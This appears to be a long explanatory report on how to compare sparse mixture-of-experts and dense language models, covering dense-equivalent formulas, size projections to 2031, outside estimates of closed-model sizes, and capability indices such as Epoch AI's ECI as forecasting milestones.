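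| Part of the cost | Dense equivalent of GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 275 billion |
| Size of the attention parts | 300 billion |
| Number of layers | 400 billion |
| Data sent between chips | 635 billion |
| Parameters read from memory | 1.8 trillion |

The relevant row depends on how the operator runs the model. When a model reads a prompt, it processes all the tokens at once, so arithmetic takes most of the time and GPT-4 costs about as much to run as a dense model with 275 billion parameters. The same is true when an operator generates text slowly for many users at once.

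In fast generation from a short prompt, reading memory and sending data between chips take longer than the arithmetic. Erdil assumed that memory and communication matter about equally, and that communication time depends equally on the number of layers and the amount of data sent. This gives memory a weight of a half and the other two a quarter each:

1,800^0.5 × 400^0.25 × 635^0.25 ≈ 950 billion parameters

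The weights are a judgement, and a different chip or network would change them. Erdil's general formula multiplies the total parameter count by the number of active experts to the power of 0.63, then divides the result by the number of all experts to the power of 0.44. For Mixtral 8x22B, which has two of eight experts active, this gives about 90 billion parameters. For GPT-4, it gives about 820 billion rather than 950 billion, because it assumes that a sparse model has as many layers as a dense model with the same number of active parameters, and GPT-4 reportedly has more, at 120.

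Even the memory equivalent can be smaller than the total parameter count. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) gives a formula for the average number of experts used in a layer with n experts, when each token uses one in s of them and the model processes b tokens together. The average is n × (1 − (1 − 1/s)^b). For GPT-4, n is 16 and s is 8, so one token uses two experts and ten tokens together use about 12. Using Erdil's figure of 55 billion parameters for attention, the memory equivalent would be about 275 billion for one token and 1.3 trillion for ten, and would approach 1.8 trillion as the number of tokens grew. With long prompts, attention accounts for most of the cost of running the model, and it varies so much between models that Erdil found it hard to give any equivalent size.

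Dense equivalents help analysts estimate the size of closed models. Suppose an analyst finds that a model generates text as fast as a dense model with 950 billion parameters would. If the model is sparse and built like GPT-4, it has closer to 1.8 trillion parameters in total, of which 275 billion are active. The analyst can't tell from the speed which design the model has, and none of these numbers measures how well it performs.

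### The geometric-mean rule

People who compare open models often use a much simpler conversion, the geometric mean of the two parameter counts:

dense equivalent = √(total × active) = active × √(sparsity ratio)

The geometric mean of total and active parameters gives a dense equivalent of about 158 billion parameters for DeepSeek-V3 and 280 billion for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This rule is understandably popular, since it needs only two numbers, which most developers of open models publish. Its origin is unclear, and no study seems to have tested it directly. Neither Clark and colleagues nor Abnar and colleagues propose or test it, but their results allow an indirect check.

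The geometric-mean rule can be right at only one model size under Clark and colleagues' scaling law. For a model with 128 experts and a sparsity ratio of about 43, the rule always puts the dense equivalent at 6.6 times the active parameter count. The law's multiplier falls as the model grows, from 10.4 at 5 million active parameters to 2.4 at 10 billion. The two agree at about 54 million, which is tiny by current standards. At 10 billion active parameters, the rule gives a dense equivalent of 66 billion parameters, while the law gives 24 billion.

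Abnar and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. They trained models at five compute budgets, with 0 to 98 per cent of the experts inactive for each token, and found the best model size for each combination of budget and sparsity. They also fitted a formula that predicts loss from total parameters, training tokens and sparsity. The formula gives a predicted loss for each of their best sparse models at 10²⁰ FLOP, and interpolating between their best dense models gives the size of a dense model with the same loss.

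| Inactive experts | Total parameters | Active parameters | Geometric mean | Dense model with the same predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.2 billion | 0.45 billion | 1.2 billion | 1.4 billion |
| 95% | 5.0 billion | 0.34 billion | 1.3 billion | 1.8 billion |
| 98% | 9.6 billion | 0.26 billion | 1.6 billion | 2.3 billion |

Here the rule's estimates are too low by between an eighth and a third. The last row is less reliable. Abnar and colleagues kept the 98 per cent models out of the fit to test the formula, and it explained 68 per cent of the variation in those models' losses, compared with 99 per cent for the models in the fit. The comparison also covers only one compute budget, and in this formula the gap widens as compute increases.

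The geometric mean is therefore too high in one study and too low in the other for all but very small models. It may be acceptable as a first guess when nothing else is available. It would fail if a sparse model could beat a dense one with the same total parameter count, because the geometric mean of active and total parameters can never exceed the total. *Can Mixture-of-Experts Surpass Dense LLMs* (2025) examines this possibility for models with equal size, data and training compute. The paper treats the question as one for experiment, although the dense model might be expected to win because it uses its full capacity on every token.

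Developers also count active parameters in different ways, though this is a smaller problem. Raschka advises checking whether a published figure includes shared experts, embeddings and the layer that produces the final prediction. The square root halves the effect of such differences, so if including the embeddings raises a developer's active count by 10 per cent, the geometric mean rises by about 5 per cent.

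### A projection of model sizes from 2023 to 2031

An online projection of the largest models' sizes from 2023 to 2031 converts sparse models to a dense equivalent. It treats a sparse model as three times as efficient to train as a dense one at a sparsity ratio of 8, and six times as efficient at a ratio of 30.

For 2028, the forecaster starts from an estimate of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for the largest training run, based on the expected supply of chips and electricity. The forecaster then estimates the best number of training tokens per active parameter, taking 40 for a dense model from Meta's report on Llama 3 and multiplying it by six for a sparsity ratio of 30, which gives 240. By the rule of six, training compute is then 6 × 240 × N², where N is the number of active parameters. Solving for N gives 3.7 trillion active parameters and about 900 trillion training tokens.

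But the forecaster assumes that only 200 trillion different tokens exist, so the data fall short by a factor of 4.5. The forecaster splits this shortfall evenly between enlarging the model and repeating the data, scaling each by the square root of 4.5, or about 2.1. The result is a model with 7.9 trillion active and 240 trillion total parameters, trained on the same text about twice.

The table adds a dense equivalent, which is the active count multiplied by three up to 2027 and by six afterwards. The conversion assumes that the sparse model and its dense equivalent are trained on the same amount of text. That was roughly true in the 95 per cent row of the previous table, where the sparse model used 49 billion tokens and the dense one about 46 billion.

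| Year | Training compute | Total parameters | Active parameters | Dense equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.3 trillion | 0.17 trillion | 0.5 trillion |
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 10 trillion | 1.3 trillion | 3.9 trillion |
| 2027 | 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 30 trillion | 3.8 trillion | 11 trillion |
| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 240 trillion | 7.9 trillion | 47 trillion |
| 2029 | 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 650 trillion | 22 trillion | 130 trillion |
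| 2031 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 1,400 trillion | 48 trillion | 290 trillion |

Between 2027 and 2028, total parameters grow eightfold, active parameters double and the dense equivalent grows about fourfold. Most of the jump in the total comes from a higher sparsity ratio, which the forecaster expects once chips with enough memory become available. On these numbers, the largest model passes 100 trillion parameters in 2028 by total count and in 2029 by dense equivalent. By active count, it remains below that level in 2031.

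The conversion also affects the forecast of capability. Training compute grows 15-fold from 2026 to 2028, and efficiency doubles from threefold to sixfold, so effective compute grows 30-fold. The forecaster lowers this to perhaps 20-fold because of the data shortage. Compute grows another 11-fold from 2028 to 2031, but the sparsity ratio stays at 30, so sparsity adds no further gain.

The threefold and sixfold gains are read from a chart by Abnar and colleagues, who don't state either multiplier. The chart plots the lowest loss at each level of sparsity for five compute budgets, so a reader can find the budget at which a dense model matches a sparse model's loss. Their fitted formula gives similar values at 10²⁰ FLOP, about 3.3 when one in ten experts is active and 5 when one in 20 is. These values happen to be close to the square roots of 10 and 20, which may make the geometric-mean rule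 look better supported than it is. The chart's ratios are of total to active experts, and the same models have a lower ratio of total to active parameters.

The larger concern is that the forecast extrapolates far beyond the experiments. The researchers' biggest budget was 10²¹ FLOP, and the projected run for 2031 is 220 million times as large. From 2028 on, the projected models are also trained on the same text two to four times. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* found that mixture-of-experts models overfit more than dense ones to repeated data, so some of the sixfold gain could disappear just when the projection starts to rely on it. If the gain at a ratio of 30 were only threefold, the dense equivalent for 2031 would be about 145 trillion parameters for the same training run, half the figure in the table. A full recalculation would also change the number of tokens per parameter.

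### Does a conversion carry over to other recipes?

Any conversion depends on how the models behind it were trained, including the data, the number of tokens, the size of the experts and the routing method. Critics object that a formula fitted to one training setup may fail on another. Clark and colleagues warn that their values are valid only at 130 billion training tokens, although they found evidence that the general analysis holds at other token counts. Their results also vary with the routing method. For a model with 1 billion active parameters and 128 experts, the coefficients for HASH and RL-R give an effective count of roughly 2.5 to 3 billion, compared with 3.8 billion for S-BASE.

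DeepSeek-V3 shows how large the error can become. A model of Clark and colleagues' design would need about 52 experts to match DeepSeek-V3's sparsity ratio of 18. For that many experts and 37 billion active parameters, their S-BASE formula gives an effective count of only 62 billion. The comparison with Llama 3.1 405B suggests a much higher figure. DeepSeek-V3's loss on the Pile was 1.1 per cent higher than Llama's. If loss falls with size as it did among Clark and colleagues' dense models, a dense model with the same loss as DeepSeek-V3 would be about 13 per cent smaller than Llama, or 350 billion parameters.

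Sparsity explains only part of this nearly sixfold gap, because DeepSeek and Meta used different data. DeepSeek also trained on more than a hundred times as many tokens as Clark and colleagues, and sent each token to several small experts rather than a single large one. This example isn't enough to separate these causes, but a forecaster who trusted the formula in 2022 would have badly underestimated DeepSeek-V3.

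Supporters of conversion can reply that fitted laws normally need updating, and that the main pattern held when the training recipe changed. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) fitted the form of Abnar and colleagues' law to new training runs, using a different definition of sparsity. At all five compute budgets, as sparsity increased, the best total parameter count rose, the best active count fell and the loss improved. The fits were tight, and the researchers excluded the largest models from them to test whether the law could predict results at larger scales.

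This is good evidence that a sparse model should count for more than its active parameters alone. It is weaker evidence for any particular conversion rate, because the researchers fitted the law separately for each level of splitting experts into smaller ones. A forecaster would need to know how finely a future model divides its experts to choose the right coefficients.

Other researchers have tried to include more variables in the formula. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) draws on more than 280 experiments and adds the amount of training data as a variable, alongside active parameters and the number of experts. With this law, a forecaster no longer has to assume that every model trains on 130 billion tokens. But the paper's largest models have 2.7 billion active and 5 billion total parameters, so applying the law to DeepSeek-V3 would still require a long extrapolation. *Towards Principled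 Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) reviews this literature and finds that studies reach different conclusions but broadly agree that total parameters, active parameters or both matter most.

Conversion seems most useful for comparing models with similar recipes, or for showing how much a forecast depends on the assumed gain from sparsity. It is risky for questions with a fixed threshold. Suppose forecasters had been asked in 2022 when a sparse model would first match a dense one with 100 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3 would count as 62 billion by Clark and colleagues' formula, which is too few, but as 158 billion by the geometric mean, which is easily enough. The resolution criteria would have to name the formula in advance.

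## The case for forecasting measured capability instead of size

Forecasters can also predict what a system will be able to do, rather than its size or computation. The milestone could be a given score on a set of tests instead of 100 trillion parameters. Such a forecast treats dense and sparse models alike, because a model meets the milestone by reaching the score, regardless of how many parameters it stores or uses. BaGuaLu and Persia couldn't have settled such a forecast, since neither paper reports a test score at the largest size. Anyone with access to a model can run the tests, even if its developer publishes nothing about how it works.

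This view has gained support since the forecasts of 2020, because better models have not always been larger and most leading companies have stopped publishing their models' sizes.

### Better models that were smaller

If the largest language models had kept growing as fast as they did between GPT-3 and GPT-4, they would have had close to 10 trillion parameters by the end of 2024. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) estimated that GPT-4o had only about 200 billion and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion.

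Those two figures are guesses, but the published sizes of open models support the same conclusion. Mistral Large 2 and Llama 3.3 70B, dense models with 123 and 70 billion parameters, scored better overall on benchmarks than the original GPT-4. Both are smaller than GPT-4 whether we count its reported 1.8 trillion total parameters or the roughly 275 billion it uses for each token. Neither count therefore restores the old link between size and performance.

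Erdil gave several reasons for the change. Once millions of people were using these models, it made sense to train smaller ones on more text, since they cost less to run. Developers also trained small models to imitate large ones, a method called distillation. New scaling laws in 2022 implied that developers should use fewer parameters and more data for the same compute. Fast generation became more valuable with models that write out long chains of reasoning, and training on text generated by other models let developers use compute without adding parameters.

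He expected models to grow again, and gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4. The companies haven't published the sizes, so nobody outside them can say for certain whether he was right.

Training compute has also been an unreliable guide to capability. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks, such as coding and search, despite its smaller training run. Developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for the later stages of training. New methods for training models to reason then made the later stages so effective that developers could cut pretraining compute about tenfold, without using more in the later stages or losing performance. These ratios are rough, and the comparison between the two models covers only their final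 training runs. GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included.

According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a news article in Transformer, GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue the GPT series' growth. The article also quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

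The largest models have probably grown again since then. *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031*, the online projection that converts sparse models to dense equivalents, assumes 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest training run of 2026 and guesses that the model is Anthropic's Mythos 5. If so, developers have passed the level that GPT-5 skipped. The years in between show that a forecaster can't safely rank individual models by size or compute, though they don't show that size has stopped mattering.

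### The question about GPT-4's size

RyanBeck opened a Metaculus question on GPT-4's parameter count in December 2022, about three months before OpenAI released the model. The 70 forecasters ended with a community estimate of 1.765 trillion, close to the unofficial figure of 1.8 trillion. Metaculus resolved the question as Ambiguous on 17 January 2025, presumably because OpenAI had never confirmed a number.

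The forecasters may have been right to within a few per cent, but they got no credit for it. If the question had been about GPT-4's score on a particular exam, anyone with access to the model could have checked the answer soon after its release.

### Estimating size from price and speed

Without official figures, outsiders have to infer a model's size from its behaviour. One clue is how fast and cheaply a company can run it. A smaller model can usually generate text faster and at a lower price. Erdil compared these figures:

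| Model | Tokens per second for each user | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | not given | $60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | up to about 55 | $30 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 100–150 | $10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 60 | $15 |

He then calculated what it would cost to run GPT-4, and scaled-down versions of it, on Nvidia chips at $3 per chip-hour. Only a model much smaller than GPT-4 could comfortably exceed 100 tokens per second. The version that best matched GPT-4o had roughly 200 billion parameters, about an eighth of GPT-4's size, though he said this estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. At Sonnet's price and speed, revenue might just have covered the cost of running the original GPT-4. Since Anthropic presumably charges more than its costs, he put Sonnet well below that size.

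Erdil's comparison models are scaled-down versions of GPT-4 with the same proportion of active parameters, so GPT-4o could have more total parameters than he estimated if it is much sparser than GPT-4.

Prices also include a markup that outsiders don't know. *GPT-4.5*, a page of notes on that model, lists it at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $15 for GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 is therefore 15 times as expensive for input and ten times as expensive for output. With the $10 output price that Erdil gives for a later GPT-4o, the output ratio is also 15. An outsider can't tell whether that price fell because GPT-4o had become smaller or because OpenAI had accepted a lower margin.

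Epoch AI likewise cautions that prices don't necessarily reflect the cost of running a model. OpenAI doubles its input price for GPT-5.6 requests above 272,000 tokens, while Anthropic charges the same rate at any length. Epoch AI also measured how long models took to begin answering. The delay grew disproportionately with prompt length for two GPT-5.6 models, while the Claude models behaved very differently. Speed therefore depends partly on how a model processes long texts, which can't be inferred from its parameter count.

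### Estimating size from rare facts

Li (2026), the chief scientist of the AI assistant company Pine AI, estimated models' size from the outside in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* by testing their knowledge of rare facts. A model can work out the answer to a sum, but it has to have stored the date an obscure university opened, and storing more facts takes more parameters.

The test has 1,400 questions, 200 at each of seven levels of difficulty. An easy question is what the capital of Norway is, and a very hard one is which country Tadekho Hill is in (Canada). GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions, mostly easy ones, and 557 come from Wikidata, an open database of facts. Another 345 require the model to name a computer scientist's field and one of their papers, systems, institutions or co-authors. Li added the remaining 97 by hand or from earlier versions.

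Li sorted the questions into seven levels using six models of increasing size. A question belongs to the third level, for example, if the third model answers it correctly but the second doesn't. Questions that all six get wrong go into the hardest level. Another AI model marks the answers, and the final score is the average over the seven levels.

Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters:

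accuracy = 0.159 × log₁₀(N) + 0.242

N is the total number of parameters in billions. A tenfold increase in size raises accuracy by about 16 percentage points, and the line explains 91 per cent of the variation in accuracy. To estimate a closed model's size, Li solves the formula for N. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6 per cent, so log₁₀(N) is (0.826 − 0.242) / 0.159, or 3.67, which gives about 4.7 trillion parameters. One more percentage point of accuracy would raise the estimate by 16 per cent.

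Li predicted the size of each open model from the others, with a typical error of a factor of about 1.5. The prediction was within a factor of two for 72 per cent of the models, and the 90 per cent range extends to a factor of 3.2 in either direction.

Li's formula puts GPT-4, which scored 68.6 per cent, at about 620 billion parameters, and GPT-4o, which scored 65.4 per cent, at about 390 billion. By this measure, GPT-4 is 1.6 times as large as GPT-4o, whereas Erdil's figures make it nine times as large. Although Li's ranges are wide enough to include both of Erdil's numbers, the two methods give very different estimates of how much OpenAI's models shrank.

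Of the 93 open models, 41 are sparse. Among the sparse models, total parameters explain 67 per cent of the variation in accuracy, and active parameters explain 41 per cent. In the first version of the paper, from April 2026, the figures were 79 and 51 per cent. Li's separate lines for dense and sparse models predict that a sparse model with 671 billion total parameters, the size of DeepSeek-V3, would score about 69 per cent. A dense model of the same size would score 67 per cent, and one with 37 billion parameters, DeepSeek-V3's active count, would score only 48 per cent.

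### The critique and Li's revision

The first version of Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* estimated GPT-5.5 at about 9.7 trillion parameters, which attracted attention on Twitter. Benjamin and Lawrence reran the analysis with Li's published code and reported their results in *Sanity-checking “Incompressible Knowledge Probes”* (2026).

The original scoring deducted a full point for each wrong answer, so a model that guessed a lot could score below zero on the hard levels. The paper said that such scores stayed negative, but the code raised them to zero. This mostly helped small models, which tend to guess. For models below a billion parameters, average accuracy was about −0.39 without this floor and 0.05 with it. For models above 500 billion, the floor raised it only from 0.51 to 0.57. The floor therefore narrowed the gap between small and large models, so each extra point at the top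 implied a much larger increase in size.

Benjamin and Lawrence also flagged 131 questions, 9.4 per cent of the total, as ambiguous or wrong. For instance, the expected location of Cape Simpson was Greenland, but Alaska and Antarctica also have capes of that name. A quarter of the questions about researchers involved names shared by at least two well-cited researchers.

Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence take the drop as evidence that the method is too sensitive to support any specific figure, and they don't claim that 1.5 trillion is the true size.

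They accept that total parameters predict recall better than active ones, but by much less than Li's percentages suggest. Most of the sparse models had between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and a narrow range makes any variable look like a poor predictor. The typical error in predicting a model's size was a factor of 1.69 with active parameters and 1.49 with total parameters.

Li revised the paper in July 2026 and thanked the critics in the new version. The new analysis no longer penalises wrong answers, so the floor has no effect, and it drops 89 ambiguous questions. The revised estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90 per cent range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

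The revision fixes the mismatch between paper and code, but the estimate still depends heavily on the scoring rule. Li compares different penalties, with and without the floor, and gets estimates for GPT-5.5 from 972 billion to 4.9 trillion parameters. The lowest estimates come from poorly fitting lines, but even the rules that explain at least 90 per cent of the variation give a range of 2.2 to 4.9 trillion. Li prefers no penalty because it leaves nothing to adjust. That is a sensible principle, but the choice also puts the headline figure near the top of the range.

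Without a penalty, a model that declines to answer gets the same score as one that doesn't know. The estimated sizes of successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, without extended reasoning, are 892 billion parameters for 4.5, 1.3 trillion for 4.6, 538 billion for 4.7 and 236 billion for 4.8. Li attributes the decline to more frequent refusals. Letting DeepSeek-V4-Pro reason before answering raised its score by 17.3 points and multiplied its estimated size by about 12, although its parameters didn't change.

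These estimates would therefore be a poor basis for settling a bet. A company could lower its model's apparent size by training it to refuse more questions, and the code for Pine AI's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes (IKP)* (2026) includes a document on how easily an operator could manipulate the result. The sample output in that document gives 400 billion parameters for GPT-4.1, while the revised paper gives 2.2 trillion. The sample may be out of date, but someone who used it to settle a bet would get a very different answer.

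Li's data also provide some of the best evidence that capability has become less tied to size. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, scores for open models of the same size rose by about two percentage points a month. Recall of rare facts at a given size hardly changed, and Benjamin and Lawrence confirmed this under several alternative assumptions. The GPQA result rests on only 30 models and on scores published by their developers, but the difference between the two trends is large. Parameter count is a rough guide to how much a model remembers, but its relationship to problem-solving ability changes from year to year.

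### The Epoch Capabilities Index as a milestone

A single benchmark is a poor target for a long-range forecast, because models may soon answer nearly everything correctly. Li lists MMLU and three other well-known tests that leading models have almost exhausted. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with this by combining dozens of benchmarks. It gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, s, chosen so that this formula fits the observed scores as closely as possible:

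expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

Epoch AI scales its capability index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, a model at 150 would score 88 per cent, one at 160 would score 98 per cent and one at 170 would score 99.8 per cent. Because this benchmark can barely separate the last two models, harder ones are needed to tell them apart, and the index can keep rising as long as people keep writing them.

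According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI score has risen steadily by 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models in September 2024. Models without reasoning training have improved by 6 points a year. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 at the start of that period, and adding 14 points a year gives about 164 for early September 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that month, and Epoch AI gives it a score of 167, so the trend has held up well.

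A forecaster could now predict when a model will first score 181. If scores rise 14 points a year from Astra's, that would happen around September 2027. The resolution criteria wouldn't need to mention parameters, experts or FLOP.

Forecasts of capability scores would still need some care. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 144.6, with a 90 per cent range of 142.6 to 147.3, equal to four months of progress at the current rate, so the criteria should specify whether the central estimate is enough. They should also specify which edition of the data counts, because scores can shift slightly when Epoch AI updates it. These problems are small compared with the tenfold range in estimates of GPT-5.5's size.

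A general index may also be too broad for some purposes. Epoch AI has a separate version for cybersecurity, and its *Data Insights* reports that the best open model on that index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, trails the best closed models by six to seven months. Measuring that gap did not require knowing the size of any closed model.

*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single score with four: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (carrying out tasks independently) and older question-answering tests. In its results, AI has passed every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning, though this may partly reflect broad recall. Human experts still lead on fluid intelligence, but AI would overtake the top groups in 2027 and 2028 if progress followed a straight-line trend. Four of the ten runs of the statistical model gave a different solution,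 which shifts these dates by a few months to several years.

The choice of benchmarks may affect how a capability index compares dense and sparse models, even though the index's formula ignores architecture. If extra experts mainly help a model remember facts, an index with many factual tests will favour sparse models more than one with many reasoning tests.

### Limits of the tests and of the trend

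Some capability measures are easier to interpret than an ECI score but reach their upper limit sooner. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* uses the time horizon alongside the ECI to look for changes in the pace of progress. It takes the logarithm of the horizon, so that repeated doubling appears as a roughly straight line.

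METR finds a model's horizon by fitting a curve to its success rate on tasks of different lengths and locating the length at which that rate falls to 50 per cent. If the model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, there are too few failures to locate that length. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A forecast that AI will reach a horizon of 160 hours is clear, but nobody can resolve it until someone has built and timed enough longer tasks.

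The ECI is less likely to hit a sudden limit, but its units mean little outside the index. Unlike a horizon of 16 hours, a score of 181 does not describe a kind of work, so forecasters who care about a specific danger or economic effect would still have to judge what score it requires.

A capability trend also doesn't show what causes the improvement. Epoch AI noted in September 2025 that compute for the later stages of training might be growing tenfold every four months. Starting from 1 per cent of pretraining compute, it would equal pretraining compute after eight months, and further increases would then cost developers much more. Epoch AI concluded that this growth could hardly last much more than a year. An analyst who looked only at capability scores would have missed this limit. The omission has done little harm so far, since the ECI has continued to rise at about the same rate, but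 the trend might change if developers had to stop increasing training compute.

Suppose they did, and GPT-6 Astra remained the starting point. If growth in compute accounts for half of the 14 points a year, progress would slow to 7 points a year, and reaching 181 would take two years instead of one. If it accounts for four-fifths, progress would slow to 2.8 points a year, and the same gain would take five years. The ECI trend fits both cases equally well. To choose between them, a forecaster needs to estimate how much each increase in compute raises capability, and for sparse models that depends on whether their advantage over dense ones changes with scale.

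## Whether the advantage of sparse models grows or shrinks with scale

Suppose a dense model and a sparse one each use 50 billion parameters per token and train on the same text, but the sparse model stores another trillion parameters in its experts. If the benefit of those extra parameters fades as models grow, the two will perform about equally well, and a forecaster can count both as 50-billion-parameter models. If the benefit persists or grows, counting them alike will underestimate the sparse model's performance, even at the largest sizes.

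Researchers can express the advantage of sparse models as a compute multiplier, which is how many times as much training compute a dense model needs to reach the sparse model's loss. Early studies found that the advantage shrinks with scale. Later studies mostly found that it holds steady or grows, but their models were far smaller than the ones forecasters care about.

### The predicted size limit

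According to Clark and colleagues, Mikel Artetxe and others compared dense models with 512-expert sparse models in 2021 and found that the performance gap narrowed with scale. Clark's group saw the same pattern with all three of their routing methods (S-BASE, RL-R and HASH), of which S-BASE did best.

If this decline continues, experts stop helping once a model is large enough. In the fitted law, the effect of experts on the logarithm of the loss is (b + c log N) × log Ê, where N is the number of active parameters and Ê is the adjusted number of experts. Since b is negative and c is positive, the effect reaches zero when log N = −b/c. This happens at 937 billion active parameters for S-BASE, and at 85 billion and 83 billion for the weaker methods, RL-R and HASH. Under the fitted law, experts would therefore not improve a model the size of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, if it used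 either of the weaker methods.

These limits are very sensitive to small errors. Putting the published three-decimal coefficients into the same formula gives 1 trillion for S-BASE, 32 billion for RL-R and 215 billion for HASH. Clark and colleagues warn that an error in the second decimal place of b moves the limit by orders of magnitude.

They also used RL-R to train one larger model, with 7 billion active parameters and 64 experts. After 100 billion tokens, it clearly beat a dense model of the same active size. If b had been off by just 0.01, the predicted limit would have been 9 billion parameters and the advantage should have nearly disappeared. The result makes a limit that low unlikely, but it can't confirm one at 85 billion. They also used different training settings from the main experiments, so they couldn't compare the model's loss with their law's prediction.

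### The same 130 billion tokens for every model

Every model in the main experiments trained on 130 billion tokens, which is about 7,900 tokens per parameter for the smallest dense model and 100 for the largest. With the same number of tokens, a model at the predicted limit of 937 billion active parameters would have only one token for every seven active parameters. For comparison, DeepSeek-V3 trained on 400 tokens per active parameter.

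Experts run short of data sooner than the rest of the model because each one processes only some of the tokens. With 128 experts and even routing, each expert gets about a billion of the 130 billion training tokens. That is about 480 tokens per parameter in the smallest model, where an expert has 2.1 million parameters, but about 30 in the largest, where it has 34 million. A dense model's feed-forward layers process all the tokens, so enlarging both kinds of model without adding data puts the sparse one at a growing disadvantage.

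Clark and colleagues expected the size limit to rise with more training data, and they have some direct evidence that it does. They trained extra versions of their smallest model on about half a trillion tokens, four times their usual amount. The loss fell by 0.05 in the dense version and by 0.07 in the version with 512 experts. The limit is better read as a forecast for developers who enlarge their models without adding data, which developers have not done since.

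### Finer experts and longer training

*Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski et al., 2024) reached the opposite conclusion, that the efficiency gap between dense and sparse models widens as model size and training budget increase.

Their study let the amount of training data vary and introduced granularity, a measure of how finely a model divides its experts. Each of Clark's experts was as large as an ordinary feed-forward layer. A developer can instead split each expert into, say, four smaller ones and send each token to four times as many. The arithmetic per token stays about the same, but the router has many more combinations to choose from. Krajewski and colleagues fitted a law to model size, training tokens and granularity, and used it to find the best configuration for each compute budget. Experts as large as a feed-forward layer were almost never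 the best choice.

Abnar and colleagues describe this work as a refutation of diminishing returns, at least for models whose expert size and training length can be adjusted. Their own experiments support it, since raising the share of inactive experts lowered the loss at about the same rate at all five compute budgets. Their formula for the loss is:

L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + d/((1 − S)^δ × N^γ) + e

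L is the loss, N the total number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and S the share of experts that are inactive for each token. The first two terms fall as N and D grow. The third term falls as the model becomes sparser, because the fitted λ is negative.

A constant reduction in loss can still mean a growing compute multiplier. Suppose a dense model's loss falls in proportion to compute to the power of −0.05. Lowering it from 3.0 to 2.9 then takes twice as much compute, while lowering it from 2.0 to 1.9 takes 2.8 times as much. If sparsity lowers the loss by 0.1 at both levels, its compute multiplier is larger at the larger scale.

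*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, which uses the same form of law, calls the third term the "sparsity floor". The term contains neither N nor D, so enlarging a dense model or giving it more data doesn't reduce it. Taken literally, the law implies that a good enough sparse model would have a lower loss than a dense model could reach with any amount of compute. The multiplier would then be infinite, but no experiment has come close to testing this.

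### Comparisons at a fixed total size

A developer with limited memory needs to know whether a sparse model can beat a dense one with the same total number of parameters. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws: Mixture of Experts Can Be Memory Efficient* (Ludziejewski et al., 2025) finds that it can. The sparse model uses fewer parameters on each token, so it can train on more data with the same compute. With 10²¹ FLOP, a dense model with 5 billion parameters can train on 33 billion tokens, while a sparse model of the same total size with a sparsity ratio of 5 can train on 167 billion. None of the models in the study was much larger than this.

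Abnar and colleagues found that at a fixed total size and compute budget, loss first falls as sparsity increases, then rises because a small model ends up with too few active parameters. The best level of sparsity is higher for larger models. The paper contradicts itself on how this level changes with compute. In one passage, it falls as the budget grows, but in the summary of findings, it rises. The first seems more plausible, since a developer with more compute and the same memory can use more parameters on each token.

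*Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) fixed the total size and the number of tokens, and let compute vary. It reported 446 experiments on models with 133 million to 3.4 billion total parameters and 10 to 50 billion tokens, then checked its law on models with up to 9 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. By this law, loss is lowest when 43 per cent of the parameters are active in a model with 20 billion parameters, and 20 per cent in a model with a trillion, which are sparsity ratios of only 2.3 and 5. Taking cost into account lowered the best share to between 5 and 9 per cent, or ratios of 11 to 20.

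The low ratios don't contradict the finding that sparser models do better at equal compute. Zhao and colleagues look for the lowest loss without penalising extra active parameters, so their best model naturally uses more of them. Their law agrees with the other recent work on the effect of scale, since the best level of sparsity rises with model size.

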